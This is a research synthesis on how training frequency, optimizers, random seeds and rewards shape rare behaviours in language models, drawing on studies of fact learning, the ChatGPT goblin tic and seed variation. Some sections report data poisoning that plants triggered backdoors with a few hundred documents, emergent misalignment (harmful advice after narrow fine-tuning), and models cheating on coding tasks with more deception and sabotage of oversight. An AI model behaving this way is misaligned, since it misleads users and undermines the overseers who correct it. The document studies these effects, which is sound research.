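### When rare facts compete for space

A model may not learn a fact repeated thousands of times if it can reduce its loss more by learning something else. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed ordinary web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. The training program shuffled a biography's sentences and chose new wording each time the biography appeared.

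A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of its training data or less. Recall began to improve steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost nothing when their share was 30% but about 80% of the facts when it was 40%.

Gu and colleagues then trained the smaller model for much longer, with biographies making up a fifth of the data. The model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. As the share of biographies fell, the number of training steps needed to learn them rose at least exponentially.

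Their explanation treats a model as a container with limited space. Suppose p is the exposure frequency of a fact. Using one more bit of the model's capacity to store it lowers the average loss by p. Using that bit for web text lowers the loss by (1 − r) × m, where r is the share of biographies in the data and m is how much the extra bit improves predictions of web text. A model that makes the best use of its capacity will store the fact only if

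p > (1 − r) × m.

Larger models have already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so m is smaller for them and rarer facts become worth storing. In a test with biographies that appeared at widely varying frequencies, the lowest frequency at which a model reliably learned facts was proportional to 1/(model size)^1.15. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28.

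It also follows that a developer can get a model to learn more facts by including fewer of them in the training data. When the 410-million-parameter model was trained on a mix containing all 1.28 million biographies, it recalled almost none. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the biographies, so that each appeared four times as often, the model recalled about 23.5% of the full set, or nearly all of those kept. Recall rose to 39.8% of the full set when they kept 56%, but fell to nearly zero when they kept 62.5%.

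This limit is at least as sharp as a drift barrier, but it has a different cause. The model doesn't learn the biographies because ignoring them is the best use of its limited capacity, not because of chance. Repeated runs should therefore give the same result, as they should when stochastic collapse makes a network ignore a weak pattern.

Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden change when models learned to calculate the slope of a line between two points, so the effect isn't confined to memorized facts. But a simple disposition, such as waiting if another program is editing the file, may need much less capacity than hundreds of thousands of unrelated biographies, because it is a single pattern that applies to many cases.

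### How the optimizer changes what counts as rare

A model can learn more or less about rare cases from the same data, depending on the optimizer. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model and divided its vocabulary into ten groups by frequency, each making up about a tenth of the text. Plain gradient descent hardly reduced the loss on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced it in every group.

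They got a similar result with images. They started with a standard set of handwritten digits, which has ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by marking copies of the digits with small barcodes. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half of the data, while Adam learned both halves.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose each class depends on its own parameter, and p is the share of examples that belong to the class. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, the parameter's distance from its best value after t steps is

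(1 − η × p)^t × starting distance.

With η = 1, the distance halves at every step for a class that makes up half the examples, but takes about 1,400 steps to halve for a class that makes up one example in 2,000. A much higher learning rate would speed up the rare class but make the common one unstable.

Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction, so in this example the rare class would move as fast as the common one. Kunstner and colleagues found the same contrast when they computed every gradient over all the data. Rare classes can therefore lag behind even without gradient noise, because their average pull is small and the run is too short, as with many rare behaviors in the toy model.

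Yadav, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, proved a version of this result for a very simple language model that learns only how often each token occurs. If the vocabulary has d tokens and the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank, the excess loss after T steps is at most

d / (4T) for gradient descent, and (ln d)² × ln T / (4T) for sign descent.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, gradient descent needs 25,000 steps to guarantee an excess loss of 0.1 or less, while sign descent needs about 1,600. Yadav and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can't do much better if its learning rate doesn't change with vocabulary size, because the number of steps it needs then rises almost in proportion to the number of tokens.

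Noise can cancel this advantage. Suppose a token occurs once in 100,000 tokens and each batch holds 1,000. The token is missing from 99% of batches, and in those batches the gradient points very slightly toward lowering its score. Gradient descent lowers the score by a tiny amount, but sign descent lowers it by a full step. Sign descent raises the score by a full step only in the 1% of batches that include the token, so it can push the score far too low. In a simulation with 10,000 tokens, sign descent did worse than gradient descent at batch sizes of 64 and 1,024 but better at 32,768.

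Adam averages gradients over many steps, so we can't assume it fails in the same way. Yadav and colleagues note that existing theory doesn't explain Adam's advantage, even in their simple model.

A newer optimizer, Muon, treats each large table of parameters as a whole. It breaks each update into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so patterns from common examples don't dominate those from rare ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared Muon with Adam by training a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about invented people. The most common person had 196,608 question-and-answer examples, while 16,384 people, half of the total, had six each.

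All the optimizers learned the people who appeared often in training almost perfectly. Gradient descent with momentum did poorly on the people who appeared rarely. Adam did better, and Muon learned them faster than Adam and varied less between runs. Most of the benefit came from using Muon on the parts of the network that earlier research had linked to storing facts. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) similarly reports that Muon learned both rare and frequent tokens faster than Adam in small models trained on children's stories.

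Wang and colleagues also analyzed a simple memory model in which some facts are more common than others. After one Muon update large enough for the model to recall its best-learned fact almost perfectly, it recalls every other fact nearly as well. After a gradient descent update that meets the same condition, the probability of the right answer for the least-learned fact approaches zero as the number of facts grows. Adam can produce either result, depending on how the network represents the facts.

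So there is no fixed exposure frequency below which training stops shaping a behavior. Two companies that train on the same data with different optimizers could leave different behaviors effectively unselected. But these experiments mostly cover cases where each token or fact has a fairly distinct representation. If nearly all the parameters used in a rare situation are also used for common tasks, strengthening small updates may also strengthen noise from those tasks.

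### When a few hundred documents are enough

The most direct challenge to an exposure barrier is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to test whether a small number of planted documents could make a model behave abnormally whenever a particular trigger appeared. A few hundred documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The planted text made up far less than a thousandth of a percent of the largest models' data.

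In the toy model, the number of relevant examples needed grows with the square root of the total data, so twenty times as much data should require about 4.5 times as many examples. The experiments showed no such increase. Larger models might make up for the extra noise by learning more from each document, since Chang and colleagues found that the larger OLMo model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. But Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary text while holding model size fixed, and the number of planted documents still mattered most.

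One possible explanation is that a rare trigger uses parameters that other data do not change. The total update to such a parameter would then depend on the number of relevant examples, however much other text comes between them, which fits very well with needing a constant number of examples. Ordinary text also creates no training pressure to unlearn the response, because it never contains the trigger.

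However, the parameters can't be completely isolated, because a behavior of this kind gradually weakened when the researchers continued training on ordinary text. They did not identify which parameters stored it, so the explanation remains untested. The planted examples may also have been unusually easy to learn from. They all taught the same response, which was very different from what the model would otherwise have done, so each example could produce a large gradient. In the toy model, h × d would then be large and the barrier low.

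This may also be why a few hundred documents succeeded where 3,000 exposures to each biography failed. The documents taught one rule, whereas the biographies contained 1.6 million separate facts that had to share a small model's capacity.

A few hundred consistent examples might be enough to teach the coding model to wait when it meets its own copy, even among billions of other examples, if a distinctive message always announces the copy. If the only clue is that a file has changed unexpectedly, the model has to distinguish this case from ordinary errors, and training on those errors may override what it learned about waiting.

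Low frequency in training doesn't show that a behavior is effectively unselected. A developer would also need to know how many examples there were in total, how consistently they favored one response, and whether other training discouraged that response.

### Rare successes in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, groups of attempts that all earn the same reward provide no direct training signal. In one training log, 58.8% of steps gave groups with no variation in reward, and the proportion rose over training. This rise would be expected if the model increasingly solved the same prompts on every attempt, in which case any differences between its successful solutions would go unrewarded.

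*F-GRPO* (2026) examines a less obvious problem, in which a group has both successes and failures but lacks a rare kind of success. Let μ be the chance that an attempt succeeds and τ the chance that it succeeds in the rare way. For a group of K attempts, the chance of this happening is

(1 − τ)^K − (1 − μ)^K − (μ − τ)^K.

The first term covers every group without the rare success. The other two remove groups in which all attempts fail or all succeed. If half of all attempts succeed and 1% of all attempts succeed in the rare way, the chance that a group reinforces common solutions without including the rare one is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight and 8% for groups of 256. Medium-sized groups are therefore the most likely to do this.

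Because probabilities must add up to one, strengthening common solutions can make a rare one less likely even though it earns the same reward. *F-GRPO* shrinks updates on prompts that the model already solves often. In math tests, this helped models solve more problems when they had many attempts, without a general loss of accuracy on single attempts.

The same thing could happen to a disposition. Suppose the coding model usually passes the tests by overwriting its copy's edits, but occasionally by waiting. Training could make waiting disappear even though the reward never favored overwriting. An observer who assumed the model had learned the best way to earn reward might look for a nonexistent disadvantage of waiting.

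### When reward carries no information

Training with random rewards can improve a model's accuracy, even though such rewards give no response an advantage on average. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. But random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

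Before training with random rewards, the Qwen model wrote code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. Answers with code tended to be correct more often. The training increased the share of answers with code to over 90%.

Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token with a probability of 90% never reaches its limit of 108%, since no probability can exceed 100%. Clipping holds back increases for unlikely tokens but not for very likely ones, so random rewards can strengthen what the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed the effect of clipping, the reliable improvement disappeared.

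In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned the size of the gains. They gave the Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. It had probably seen many of the problems in pretraining, so random rewards may have helped it recall answers instead of improving its reasoning. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized, accurate rewards produced steady gains but random ones did not.

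The criticism applies more to what the model learned about mathematics than to how its habits changed. An uninformative reward can still shift behavior in a consistent direction, because the training procedure favors some responses over others. This resembles mutation bias, which can make populations evolve in similar ways without selection. Such a reward doesn't help predict the shift, so we would need to know the model's existing habits and the details of the optimizer.

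### From facts to dispositions

A model that hasn't learned an invented birth date can only guess it, because the date is arbitrary. But a model with no training examples of sharing a file with a copy of itself still has dispositions that affect what it does there, such as overwriting files or asking before it deletes something. It may therefore respond strongly and consistently in a rare situation even if it learned nothing from training on that situation. This makes the thresholds for facts more useful for estimating when direct training has an effect than for predicting how the model behaves when direct training has none.

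The triggered behaviors that Souly and colleagues studied are closer to dispositions, because one response applies across many contexts. They probably show how little exposure can be enough to train a behavior when the cue is distinctive and the examples are consistent. But real training data may contain few clear examples of how to treat another copy of the model, and those examples may conflict.

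Some habits, such as ending code comments with a full stop, hardly affect a model's reward even though the model shows them constantly. Nearly all the experiments on facts varied exposure while keeping a clear difference between right and wrong answers, so they provide little evidence about such habits. The random-reward experiments come closer to this case, and in them the model's starting habits mattered more than the number of exposures.

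A more direct experiment would train otherwise identical coding models on 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 tasks in which another copy edits the same file. Some models would earn more reward for waiting and others for overwriting. The smallest number of tasks at which the two groups behaved differently would show how much training it takes for reward to determine whether a model waits or overwrites. Repeating the experiment with and without a distinctive message about the other copy would show how much that number depends on the model recognizing the situation.

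## Experiments that repeat training with a different random seed

Retraining a model with only the random seed changed is a direct way to look for the effects of noise. The runs should agree on a behavior if training determines it and differ if noise does. In the toy model, nearly all runs moved the same way at an exposure frequency of 1 in 1,000, but they split about evenly at 1 in 100,000.

A few runs can agree by luck. If each run of the coding model had an even chance of learning to wait or to overwrite, two runs would match half the time, three would all match a quarter of the time, and ten would all match about once in 500. Most of the studies below compare two to ten runs.

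The result also depends on which part of training the researchers repeat. If they repeat only fine-tuning, every run starts from the same pretrained model and shares whatever effects random noise had on it.

### Equal scores, different models

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. To look for underspecification, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues retrained models with different seeds and gave them stress tests, which use inputs unlike those in training (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

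In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50 were trained with different random seeds and were otherwise identical. The copies correctly labeled 75.9% of ordinary test photographs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones.

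Models with similar accuracy can also disagree on individual images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, accuracy varied by about 0.2 points around an average of 25.9%. But two copies trained with different seeds gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 16% for ordinary photographs. Some of this increase is expected, because models that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers.

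The same thing happened with ten models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. They performed similarly on images from the four types of camera in their training data but varied more on a fifth type. D'Amour and colleagues checked that the smaller number of images from the new camera didn't explain the difference.

They distinguish underspecification from failures that the training data encourage. For example, one model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks helped it predict the diagnosis in training, so we would expect models trained with any seed to rely on them. The retina models differed on the new camera because nothing in their training favored one way of handling its images over another.

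### Rare words in small language models

Few researchers can afford to repeat the pretraining of a language model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of repeated runs, with ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run uses different initial parameters and a different data order.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the runs at each size on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. At each position, they compared the probabilities that two runs gave to every possible next token:

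divergence = sum over tokens of p × ln(p/p′),

where p is a token's probability in one run and p′ its probability in the other. The divergence is zero if the two runs make identical predictions. If one run gives two words probabilities of 80% and 20% and the other gives them 50% each, it is about 0.19. Averaged over pairs of runs and positions in the text, the divergence went through four phases.

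| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changed | Very little; they still gave all tokens similar probabilities |
| 16 to 256 | Rose sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Fell sharply | How to use the preceding text |
| 2,000 onward | Rose slowly, mainly in larger models | How to make better use of long contexts |

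The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the runs diverged while all of them improved at predicting text. By the end, the runs agreed well on frequent tokens but were less alike on infrequent ones than they had been before training. Runs of larger models recovered more of their agreement in the last phase, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

This is roughly the pattern that a drift barrier would produce, but the comparison with untrained models can mislead. Untrained models agree because they all treat every token as about equally likely. When trained models disagree more, it is because they have learned to make more confident predictions that differ from each other, and all of those predictions may still be much better than guesses.

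Frequency is also correlated with other properties of words. Words such as "the" and "of" are common, but grammar also makes them easy to predict. Fehlauer and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for a token's word class, the previous token's class and model size, and frequency still mattered. The regression didn't include how predictable each token was. The runs agreed strongly on tokens that a trained model could predict almost with certainty, so some of the apparent effect of frequency may come from predictability.

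The largest of these models is tiny by current standards. If the trend with size continues, modern models should agree on rarer words, much as larger models reliably learned rarer facts.

Van der Wal and colleagues analyzed all fifty runs and reached a more reassuring conclusion, that training was highly consistent. Accuracy was similar across seeds, and the runs went through similar stages of learning at about the same steps. Only two runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in their loss. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of these outliers among their five runs at that size. It appears in four of the ten possible pairs, so their results may understate how closely stable runs agree.

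But van der Wal and colleagues also compared the runs' individual answers to multiple-choice questions. They used Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5, which means that two runs choose the same answer 62.5% of the time if a question has four equally popular options. So training can be very consistent in how much a model learns, even though many of the model's particular answers depend on the seed. Agreement was higher near step 1,000, at about 0.7, probably because all the runs were choosing the same wrong answers.

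In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast when they tested the ten largest models for social stereotypes. On one benchmark, the overall share of stereotyped choices differed by at most 3.94 percentage points between seeds, but the share for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by 19.44 points. Some categories had fewer than 100 pairs of sentences, and the scores of ten models choosing at random on 100 pairs would typically span about 15 points. The seeds that were least biased on one benchmark weren't the least biased on another. The seeds may therefore have affected many separate choices without giving any model a general bias about appearance.

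### When the loss favors a behavior but some runs miss it

Runs can also differ in an ability that training clearly rewards. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the PolyPythias models on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

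The ability appeared suddenly, when parts of the network learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the change, that version could do most of the task. Continuing the sequence correctly would have lowered the loss in every run, but some runs ended before the model had learned to do it.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes that, near the model size at which an ability first appears, runs with different seeds should fall into separate groups that succeed or fail. An average over all the runs can conceal this split, since it would describe neither group.

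In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two shapes were the same. Their best model was almost perfect on new kinds of objects with four of five random seeds, but did much worse with the fifth.

### A speech recognizer with uneven errors

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings and measured its word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong. The six runs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error on Common Voice.

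All the adjustable parameters started from the same values, so the seed could only affect the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Without dropout, 78% of the variation on the main fairness measure remained, so data order was probably the main cause, although small differences in the hardware's calculations may have contributed.

The main fairness measure was the difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. Ginjala and colleagues combined three seeds with three levels of audio compression, which determines how much detail reaches the language model. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression accounted for 87.5% and 90.8% of the variation.

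Some gaps mostly reflected overall accuracy. One measure of the accent gap had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate, and adjusting for accuracy removed 96% of its variation between seeds. The ethnicity gap kept 81% of its variation after the same adjustment, so the seed seems to have changed how the model treated different groups, not just its overall accuracy.

Increasing the training set to 960 hours with more varied recordings made the seed matter less. The seed had caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons, but with the larger set it did so in only six. The researchers couldn't clearly separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, but adding more of the same kind of data didn't reduce the variation between seeds, which grew 1.37-fold when they went from 100 to 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings.

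Training for three passes through the 460 hours instead of one also increased the variation between seeds, by a factor of 1.20 for the ethnicity gap and 1.68 for the accent gap. In the toy model, noise keeps moving a parameter that training doesn't push in any direction, and a run three times as long moves it about 1.7 times as far. This may explain the increases, since repeating the audiobooks adds noise but no information about unfamiliar voices. Four seeds are too few to test the 1.7 figure, but the increases are in the direction the model predicts.

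### Repeating post-training

Researchers less often use several seeds to study dispositions such as honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Those who do mostly find that a disposition changes in the same direction across seeds but by different amounts.

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express harmful views on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models with two seeds each and compared them with copies trained on secure code. The effect was statistically significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others.

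The effect was less random than that suggests, because training on insecure code lowered the alignment score with both seeds in all three of the inconsistent models. In Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, the score fell by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other. The seeds may have changed the strength of the effect without changing whether it occurred.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports the same pattern over five seeds. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the harmfulness score in the most variable case ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

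Training runs with different seeds can change a behavior in the same direction even when the training data never addressed it. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to give shorter, less heavily formatted answers in Korean, then asked it questions about people that it didn't have enough information to answer. With all three seeds, training made the model answer these questions more often, by an average of 0.82 percentage points. When Han used the same training prompts but kept the original long answers as targets, all three runs answered less often, by an average of 1.53 points. The changes are small, but they suggest that the style of the training answers has a consistent side effect.

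Political and social opinions are an example of a disposition that training selects. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on survey answers, varying the share that matched the majority view of one group or another. For Llama-3.1-8B, changing the mix of Democratic and Republican answers moved its agreement with Democrats from 0% to 99%. Two other models also shifted with the mix, so runs of a single model with different seeds would probably agree as well.

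Once the model had acquired an opinion, though, training on different data didn't always undo it. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on a balanced mix undid it, but direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, barely changed it. With GRPO, some models stayed one-sided whatever the mix, perhaps because a model that nearly always gives the same answer produces few differences in reward to learn from. A disposition that persists under a new reward may therefore be one that earlier training selected strongly.

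In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), rewarding a model for different values increased sycophancy, or inappropriate agreement with users, in some cases and reduced it in others. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that sycophancy was already high in several models before post-training and that training on human preferences was not its main source, so a reward can change a tendency that it did not create.

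### Why agreement doesn't prove selection

Runs that differ only in their seed still share an architecture and training data, and either of these can give the runs the same trait without any reward for it. Mutation bias can similarly give separate populations the same trait without selection.

Language models often use information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows that a similar pattern exists before training. In a standard language model, each token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each layer replaces the information at each position with the average of the information at that position and all earlier ones. After two layers, 61% of the information at the last position comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from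 the third.

Real networks also have residual connections, which carry each token's information past a layer unchanged. If half of each layer's output comes through these connections, the three tokens' shares of influence become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the middle token has the least. Chowdhury found this U-shape in untrained networks with random parameters, and a pretrained network kept its overall form. Repeating training with different seeds would therefore produce the same overall shape each time.

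Architecture only partly explains how models perform. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* describes experiments with small models in which the weakness in the middle of the input disappeared when the training data had no positional bias. Chowdhury measured how strongly each position influences the output, not how often the model answers correctly.

A shared starting model can have the same effect. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two sets of instructions, with three seeds for each combination. Bias scores varied moderately between seeds, but the overall pattern of biases depended more on the pretrained model than on the instructions. If they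 had repeated only the fine-tuning of one model, they might have attributed biases to the instructions that were already in the pretrained model.

### Combining the two tests

Repeating training with a different random seed shows whether noise affects a behavior, but a developer also has to change the reward to find out whether the reward affects it. The most informative change is to reverse any preference already present in training while keeping its strength and frequency the same. Adding a large reward for full stops would quickly change how the coding model ends its comments, but would only show that the habit is trainable. The original reward is the same with or without a full stop, so there is no preference to reverse and the habit is effectively unselected.

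| | Reversing the existing reward changes the behavior | Reversing it makes little difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeds agree** | Training selects the behavior. Likely example: opinions in Liu and colleagues | Shared data, architecture or starting model fixes it. Likely example: the influence of the first and last tokens in Chowdhury |
| **Seeds differ** | Training favors one outcome, but some runs miss it. Likely example: repeating a sequence in the small models of Baherwani and colleagues | Noise fixes it. Likely example: errors on unfamiliar voices in Ginjala and colleagues |

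All four examples rest partly on inference. For instance, Liu and colleagues changed the training data, and Baherwani and colleagues changed the seed. The boundaries are also gradual. In the toy model, 84% of runs move in the right direction where pull and noise balance, so a study with three seeds could easily show full agreement.

Both outcomes in the right-hand column are effectively unselected, but repeating training detects only the one caused by noise. If ten runs of the coding model all waited for the other copy to finish, a developer could swap the rewards for waiting and overwriting in the few tasks where this situation arises, then train ten more. If those models also waited, the cause would probably be something else the runs had in common, such as pretraining text about considerate programmers.

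## Observations of released models: unrewarded habits and their causes

Companies rarely repeat the full training of a model they release, so researchers trying to explain an odd habit usually have only one run to examine. The habit could come from noise, from transfer or from a reward that nobody noticed. If a reward caused it, answers with the habit should score higher at some stage of training. If it came from transfer, it should grow along with another behavior that training does reward. If it came from noise, it should show neither pattern and be about as likely to become rarer as more common at each stage of training.

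### The goblins in ChatGPT

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins more often. It might tell a user who asked about a software bug that a little goblin was hiding in the code. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is OpenAI's account of the cause.

After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem especially alarming at the time, but a larger one followed with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again.

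This time it found that goblin mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. That personality, called Nerdy, came with instructions for the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

The instruction could explain some of this, but not why goblins became more common with each release. OpenAI therefore compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Training had been unintentionally rewarding mentions of goblins.

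The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but as mentions of goblins increased with the instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. A change in shared parameters would produce this pattern. If training raises the logit for "goblin" by 0.69 in every context, the word becomes about twice as likely, whether its probability was one in 1,000 or one in 80,000. If the model had learned to mention goblins only when it had the Nerdy instruction, the rate without it would have stayed the same.

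The habit then passed to GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. Companies often train new models on text from earlier ones, and OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

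Training a model on its own outputs makes a word more common only if the sample contains the word more often than usual, as it would if it included many high-scoring playful answers. A model trained on a fair sample of its own text should use the word about as often as before. OpenAI describes this kind of loop, in which reward makes the tic more common and fine-tuning on the resulting outputs strengthens it further.

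OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The instruction bans mentions of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

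### Carried along by selection

Selection on one trait can change another through pleiotropy or hitchhiking. In pleiotropy, a single gene affects several traits, as PSP2 does in yeast, so selection for one trait can change the others. In hitchhiking, a variant spreads because it lies close to a helpful one on the same piece of DNA. Mutators sometimes spread this way.

The spread of goblins to ordinary answers resembles pleiotropy, with shared parameters in place of the gene. Before that, goblins may have spread by hitchhiking, if the Nerdy reward favored playful answers that happened to contain them. The reward might instead have favored creature words themselves. OpenAI's audit can't separate the two explanations, because outputs with and without goblins probably differed in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answer and scoring it again could test which is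 right.

The fix depends on the cause. If a habit was reinforced because it appeared alongside a rewarded trait, the developer can reward the trait without the habit, such as playful answers that contain no creatures. Recombination can similarly separate a hitchhiking variant from the helpful one beside it. If the same parameters produce the habit in two contexts, the developer has to train the model to treat the contexts differently.

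Drift explains the goblin habit poorly. A variant that became more common by drift is as likely to fall as to rise in the next generation, whereas one that hitchhikes tends to keep rising as long as its neighbor does. Goblins became more common from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and again in GPT-5.5, and the audit found a reward that favored them. Chance may still have determined which creature the models favored. If an early run of well-rewarded answers had featured dragons, the models might have favored dragons instead, but only repeated training could show this.

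Training selected for goblin mentions in Nerdy answers but at first left them effectively unselected in ordinary answers, where no reward depended on them. That changed with GPT-5.5, because a model trained on examples containing "goblin" lowers its loss by predicting the word. Training can therefore come to directly favor a habit that began as a side effect.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known example of transfer in controlled experiments is emergent misalignment, which researchers first found with insecure code and later with other kinds of data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes the original 2025 study, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect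 largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

Training on bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers, with three random seeds for each dataset. Only the incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

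Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers. A reward is a number and contains far less information than a written example, but the misalignment still spread. They traced it partly to a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on about 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

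Nadaf looked for such a pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. This suggests that the narrow training strengthened something the model already had. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In Nadaf's runs with code, the version framed as teaching material produced at least as much misalignment as the insecure version, so the original contrast may not hold for every model.

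If misalignment is a side effect of learning the narrow task, it should increase as the model learns that task better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it usually did. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried made a meaningful difference to how misaligned a model became for a given level of task learning. Because the misalignment is so closely tied to the trained behavior, it looks more like pleiotropy than noise.

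But the strength of the effect depends on the data. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models that learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions and found some misalignment even with the answers readers rated highest, and more with those they rated lowest. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it is still an open question why narrow training generalizes so broadly.

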